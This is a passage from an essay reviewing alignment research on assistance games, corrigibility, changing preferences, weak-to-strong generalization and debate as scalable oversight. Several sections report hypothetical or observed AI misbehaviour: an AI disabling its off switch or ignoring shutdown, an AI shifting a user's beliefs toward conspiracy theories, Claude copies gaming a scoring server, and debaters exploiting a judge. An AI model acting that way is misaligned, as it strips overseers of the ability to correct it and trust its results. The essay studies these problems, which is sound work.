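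*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a building-block example to show that a robot may be impossible to correct even if it is uncertain about what Alice wants and always watches what she does. Two blocks are already in place, and Alice and the robot will each add one. The shape she wants needs both new blocks at the side, while another shape needs one at the side and one on top. Alice puts hers at the side. A robot using standard IRL assumes that someone who wanted the other shape would have done this half the time, so its probability for the right shape rises from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, it rises to only 0.33, so the robot still considers the other shape more likely and puts its block on top. If b is below one third, nothing Alice does can get her the shape she wants.

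To fix this, they propose a robot that interprets her move as a deliberate signal. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have put her block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side shows which shape she wants. They proved that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. The result also assumes that she chooses almost perfectly.

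### Assistance games at scale

Researchers now call this family of models assistance games. Until recently, they had solved only very small ones, with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the person sees the house's blueprint. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next actions from what has happened so far, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for good moves.

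The assistant reduced a simulated builder's actions per house from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper reduced them only to 241. Human participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. The first assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

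Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in a similar way, with each message as a move in the game. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied assistance games to existing language models without further training. Its system lists several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. On household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer.

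These results make assistance games look much more practical than they did in 2019. But the experiments don't test Dai's case, because the Minecraft blueprint stays the same until the house is finished, and the language-model experiments used other models to simulate users with a fixed intention.

### When the person changes

Cooperative IRL treats the true reward as fixed. This assumption causes no problem if the robot has learned what Alice uses dollars for, because the crash is then a new fact about the world. But if it has learned only that she wants dollars, her preferences will seem to have changed, which the model doesn't allow. After watching her accept dollars a thousand times, the robot would probably treat her first refusal as a mistake.

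Shah told Dai he would like to see a version of cooperative IRL in which the reward changes over time, though he expected it to break down once the AI could predict the changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied a harder version in which the AI can also cause the changes. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first (a reward of −100), but it turns him into a believer, who values each further theory at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it has more than two steps. An AI that sticks to his initial preferences won't convert him, but it will keep him a believer if he starts as one.

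Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. None reliably separated welcome from unwelcome influence, since each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. Continual feedback therefore keeps an AI up to date only if the AI isn't also shaping the feedback. Carroll and colleagues were still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

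### Deference after the AI has learned all it can

Critics of reward uncertainty argue that it only postpones the problem. In the off-switch example, suppose Alice errs a tenth of the time. At q = 0.6, deferring is worth 5 and acting 2. Once the AI has learned enough to put q at 0.95, deferring is worth 8.5 and acting 9, so it stops deferring. It might stop even sooner if it can disable the switch, find out some other way whether the action is good, and act only if it is. That is worth 10q, which is 6 at the start and already better than deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the limitation that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. Critics call the general problem fully updated deference.

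Shah accepted that such an AI might disable its off switch but denied that this alone would be harmful. If the AI's candidate rewards include the true one with reasonable probability, and the AI reasons well, it should treat Alice's attempt to shut it down as strong evidence that it is doing something wrong, and stop. By the time it no longer needs her feedback, it will have found the true reward, which she would want it to maximise. The harm arises when the set of candidate rewards is wrong.

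In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) calculates the effect of a sign error in an AI's code. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One AI in ten has the sign error and believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Nothing the person says can change its choice, because it values the risky action above the safe one in both cases. In 5 percent of cases the person therefore loses 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the most the person can gain. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the instruction, the expected value rises to 0.9, but it turns negative again if the AI can avoid situations where the person can give the instruction.

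Shah similarly concluded that reward uncertainty is insufficient. It protects people only if they have specified the possible rewards correctly, but they want an off switch precisely because they may have made a mistake.

In a later debate, Christiano said that designers still need a learning procedure that would arrive at the right answer given unlimited data, because once the AI has updated on all the evidence, its uncertainty no longer makes it accept correction. Many researchers were interested in corrigibility because they hoped it would spare them this task. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that the task is hard without good assumptions about how people err. Christiano thought narrow learning could plausibly teach an AI to be corrigible well enough that the problem would not matter much. He also reported the view of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author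 of the off-switch paper, that cognitive science might keep pace with AI and supply good enough assumptions as they are needed.

I find Shah's reply correct as far as it goes, but it gives up the protection that made uncertainty attractive.

Another option is to make acceptance of shutdown a separate requirement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet a standard set of five corrigibility criteria across a class of problems where the AI can tamper with its reward or shut down. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the task reward only decides between actions the safety rewards haven't ruled out. Someone still has to write the safety rewards correctly, but that is a smaller job than specifying everything Alice wants.

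### Learning what not to do

Shah also considered a less demanding target, teaching AI systems to follow norms. He argued that ordinary AI research will keep getting better at teaching machines what to do, so safety work could concentrate on what not to do. People rely on norms for much of this. For example, Alice doesn't tell her cleaner not to smash the vases, and a visitor who sees her clean carpet knows not to cross it in muddy shoes. Shah thought that learning norms probably wouldn't count as narrow value learning, because norms belong to groups and rule out some actions without picking a best one, but that the same techniques might help. People would still set the overall direction and use norm-following AI systems as tools.

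Norms may be easier to learn than values, since people already learn them fairly well. But norms have exceptions that nobody writes down. A commenter described a robot that won't enter a burning flat to help someone because it has no invitation. Another asked whether a capable AI would find the nearest harmful plan that no norm forbids. Shah thought this very likely if the norms were fixed in advance. If the norms kept changing, they might prevent this, but they would have to change as fast as the world does.

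A third commenter worried about an AI that follows norms with superhuman skill. If people may say whatever they like and others encourage them to be interesting, human conversation gets slightly better. An AI, however, might find a sequence of words that takes control of the listener's brain and maximizes their interest, without breaking any norm. Shah agreed that this could happen and considered it part of the problem of new technologies that require norms to change quickly. But people usually change a norm after they have seen harm, and a listener in that state may be unable to report any.

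## Tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano put the extrapolation objection in terms of plans. He wrote that a clever enough machine will make much better long-term plans than people do, and that people will eventually want to use them. It will also do things in ways nobody would have thought of, which goes far beyond correcting mistakes that people easily recognise. If the machine has only learned how Alice pursues her everyday goals, it is hard to see how either it or Alice could tell a good plan of this kind from a bad one.

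Christiano nevertheless thought that narrow learning would achieve more than it first appears. He argued that some instrumental goals are useful in almost any situation, that an AI can help people deliberate, and that people with AI assistants can make very good plans themselves.

### Control, resources and options

Christiano's robust instrumental goals include staying in effective control of one's AI systems, acquiring resources, and better understanding the world and one's own wishes. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals for Alice. It would lose little in competition with other AI systems, and Alice would still control whatever it gained. It also wouldn't have to guess what she thinks about very strange cases, because it could keep asking her as conditions changed.

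The AI would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", as Christiano acknowledged. Alice is in control of a robot that she can watch and switch off. But suppose an AI asks her to approve every trade in an investment strategy she can't follow. She makes the final decision, yet she would approve a ruinous trade as readily as a good one. An AI that learned about control from household robots could easily count her approval as meaningful control.

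Dai's doubts were about the resources. In the comments under Christiano's essay, he said an AI could learn a list of useful resources, with the value people put on a gram of each in circumstances it has seen, which is fairly easy but won't generalise well. Or it could learn the general concept of a resource, and so work out what counts as one in a new environment and how to trade one against another. Shah said he had something closer to the general concept in mind, which requires a rough idea of what the resources are for. If Alice moves to an island without roads, an AI with only the list still gives petrol its old value, but an AI that knows she bought petrol to visit her friends can see that she now needs a boat.

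Dai raised the same difficulty about keeping options open, Shah's advice for an AI that is unsure what to do. Almost every choice closes some options. If Alice may want to move abroad, selling her flat makes it harder to stay, while keeping it ties up money she needs to leave. Dai compared the problem to a big multiplication table, which is simple for someone who understands multiplication but hard to extend for someone who has memorized it as separate facts. Shah replied that keeping options open is a robustly good way to help a person whose wishes are unclear, but allowed that, over a short enough period, an AI might do better to bet on the most likely goal.

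Shah had conceded that the AI would need some idea of people's final values. Dai compared such an AI to a human assistant, who doesn't try to maximise the boss's final values directly, and suggested that narrow value learning would then be an explicit algorithm for corrigibility. Shah felt "much better" about that description than about any earlier one, though it still seemed slightly wrong to him. He asked readers to treat most of what he had said as speculation. Shah's concession only partly answers Dai. An AI that knows people don't want to die can reject a plan that kills them, but that knowledge won't help it much in choosing between two unfamiliar plans that both keep them alive.

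### Help with thinking and planning

Alice may not know what she wants for the distant future, but she probably has clearer preferences about how to think it over. Christiano suggested that an AI could learn those preferences and help her avoid mistakes in her reasoning. Such mistakes presumably go against her short-term aims while deliberating, so the AI could spot them without knowing her deepest values. A good outcome might even be defined as one she would judge good after deliberating with plenty of time, many advisers and automated tools.

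A commenter replied that human deliberation may be safe only because people can't do everything they would like along the way. Someone might want to make himself 100 percent certain that God exists before thinking any further. He can't, so he keeps thinking and eventually realises that such certainty would have been a bad idea. An AI that served his preferences about deliberation might have given him the certainty at the start. This is a serious problem for Christiano's proposal, because the mistaken preference is a preference about how to think. To leave it unfulfilled, the AI would have to know already that it was a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot establish this.

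Christiano's argument about assistants does not require a theory of deliberation. If people working with AI systems can form and carry out very sophisticated plans, each system may only need to help with short-term goals. But those people have to be able to tell good help from bad.

### Judging is easier than doing

People can often judge how well a task was done even when they can't do it themselves. Learning from their comparisons can therefore take a robot past their own level, while imitation can't, as *What is narrow value learning?* points out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) compares the step from demonstrating to judging with the difference between P and NP in computer science. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. For example, filling in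 a large sudoku may take a long time, but checking a finished one doesn't.

Some problems are hard to check as well. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that the contract does what the client wants. If Alice has to compare two such contracts, she may pick the one that reads better, and training will then reward contracts that read well.

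The same limit applies to conflicts within Alice's own preferences. Shah expected some of these to be too hard for her to resolve once AI is superintelligent, but he was still optimistic for two reasons. If the remaining questions were too hard for people, the AI had probably already learned the simple parts of the reward, which he thought would probably be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. AI tools could also help people understand the questions, by doing some of the thinking for them or, more speculatively, through technologies such as brain enhancement.

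The argument about simple parts doesn't distinguish two kinds of difficulty. A question can be hard because people don't know what they want, or because they don't understand what they are judging. Alice knows she doesn't want a clause in her contract that lets the other side take her house. An AI could learn this very simple preference early. But Alice can't act on it if the clause only has that effect in combination with two others, 900 pages apart. A lot therefore depends on the tools, and on how well AI systems learn from judges who make mistakes.

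### Strong students of weak teachers

An AI trained on flawed judgements might reproduce the flaws, or it might work out what the judge was trying to say. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

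(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. A student that scores 75 percent has recovered half the gap between a teacher's score of 60 percent and a ceiling of 90 percent.

With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. Burns and colleagues explained that the teacher only has to draw out what the student already knows. The students did particularly badly at reward modelling for ChatGPT, the task closest to value learning.

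Burns and colleagues also listed reasons why the real problem may be harder. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, so they could imitate a human teacher's errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. The models they tested had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for superhuman work.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of learning, that the student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the teacher's bias. With a human judge like Alice, occasional random misreadings of a clause can cancel out over many contracts. But if she always prefers confident prose, the student has good reason to conclude that she wants confident prose, and collecting more of her judgements won't fix this and may make it worse. *An Active-Bottleneck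 Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments on language models in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated weak-to-strong generalization, even when the student was far more capable than the teacher.

One remedy is to estimate, before training starts, which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this and reports almost no loss compared with good supervision. To do the same with human teachers, researchers would need to know when human judgement is reliable on questions that nobody can answer.

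In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods on a pair of small open models and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that there were nine copies, which shared a forum and could submit their attempts to a server for scoring. The gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the result on a production model.

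The main reason for caution is that the server scored attempts using correct answers somebody already had, and nobody has such answers for tasks beyond human judgement. Anthropic's technical report limits its conclusion to problems with gradable outcomes and says that the copies of Claude also gamed the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. Anthropic considers designing good evaluations to be the bottleneck now. AI systems can therefore speed up research on weak supervision, but people still have to define success.

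### Debate as help for the judge

The alternative is to improve the judgements. In debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. With the contract, one copy defends the text and the second looks for flaws in it. Alice doesn't have to read thousands of pages. The second copy shows her the three clauses that together would make her lose the house, and she only has to decide whether it is right about them.

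In theory, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play as well as possible. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. The judge follows a single line of argument, while the debaters take into account all the lines they could have followed. But this only helps if lying is harder than exposing a lie. A dishonest debater may split a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater can then only guess where the error is. Shah and colleagues call such cases obfuscated arguments and regard them as an open problem.

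Experiments on debate before 2025 gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, at least if the debaters were skilled enough. When everyone had the same information, debate did not do significantly better than asking the weak AI judge directly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and participants were selected so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not really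 change (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

The comparison with a single adviser supports Shah's hope, since the same model helped people only when it had an opponent. The accuracy is less encouraging, because debate took people from somewhat below the 50 percent expected by chance to somewhat above it. Groups did better, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading one debate helped people answer a related question, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

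AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop may be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. These results are a problem for any scheme in which weaker AI systems take over most of the judging because people are too slow.

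Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, instead of only using it to inform a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate can give a weak judge a better training signal. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 result, in which training by debate led to less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) than ordinary training on AI feedback. They also describe one from the same year in which training by debate made models better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

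In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems work together instead of competing. They reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check, and this helped weaker judges. The approach seems promising for judges who are easily persuaded, but it works only if the dispute can be reduced to something checkable. Shah and colleagues note that an AI may have good reasons it can't put into words, for example because they rest on statistical patterns in a huge dataset.

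A 2025 study, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises, measured how often a weaker system successfully oversaw a stronger one in four games. For a given gap in ability, the weaker system succeeded most often in debate, but its success fell in every game as the stronger system improved. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank debate against other forms of oversight for AI agents in real use. That seems right, so Christiano's argument about assistants has some support for moderate gaps in ability and very little for large ones.

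### Shah's position since 2025

Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) The 2025 paper sets out the company's approach, which for very capable systems does not rely on human overseers alone. It aims to make a person's feedback as good as if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. Shah and colleagues planned to concentrate on debate, which they preferred to weak-to-strong generalization because they were more hopeful about improving the judgements than about controlling what a model learns from bad ones.

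This is close to what Shah expected in 2019, when he thought AI tools would help people judge. The paper also has a fallback that his earlier list lacked. If training fails and the AI has the wrong goals, the developer should treat it like an untrustworthy employee by limiting its access and monitoring what it does. If people turn out to be biased even about simple questions, Shah and colleagues suggest modelling the bias and correcting for it, which again requires assumptions about how people err.

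The paper considers AI at about the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults on non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence to later work. Shah defended this choice in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He said his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and that it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have foreseen every problem. Wiblin summarised Shah's view of catastrophic misalignment as "plausible but unlikely". Shah did not base this view on the good behaviour of existing models, because he had first become worried that people would struggle to follow the arguments of superhuman systems, and he thought current systems had not yet tested that.

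In the interview he also described a training method that works even when the overseer can't detect cheating. Suppose an AI has to write tests for a program and then the program itself. It could write tests that are too easy and then a bad program that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforces writing the easy tests. DeepMind's method, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), rewards each step separately, according to how useful the overseer expects it to be. Passing the tests later doesn't add to the reward for writing them, so the AI has no incentive to make them too easy.

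Wiblin pointed out that if people had graded each move of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, they would have marked down its most original moves. Shah agreed that this problem is to some extent unavoidable, because a brilliant idea and a clever cheat can look the same to the overseer. The method therefore gives up some of the superhuman plans that Christiano said people would want to use. Shah suggested having the AI explain its plans and using debate to check the explanations. He thought that with a good enough overseer, the AI could recover everything it had lost, but he doubted that anyone would achieve this in practice.
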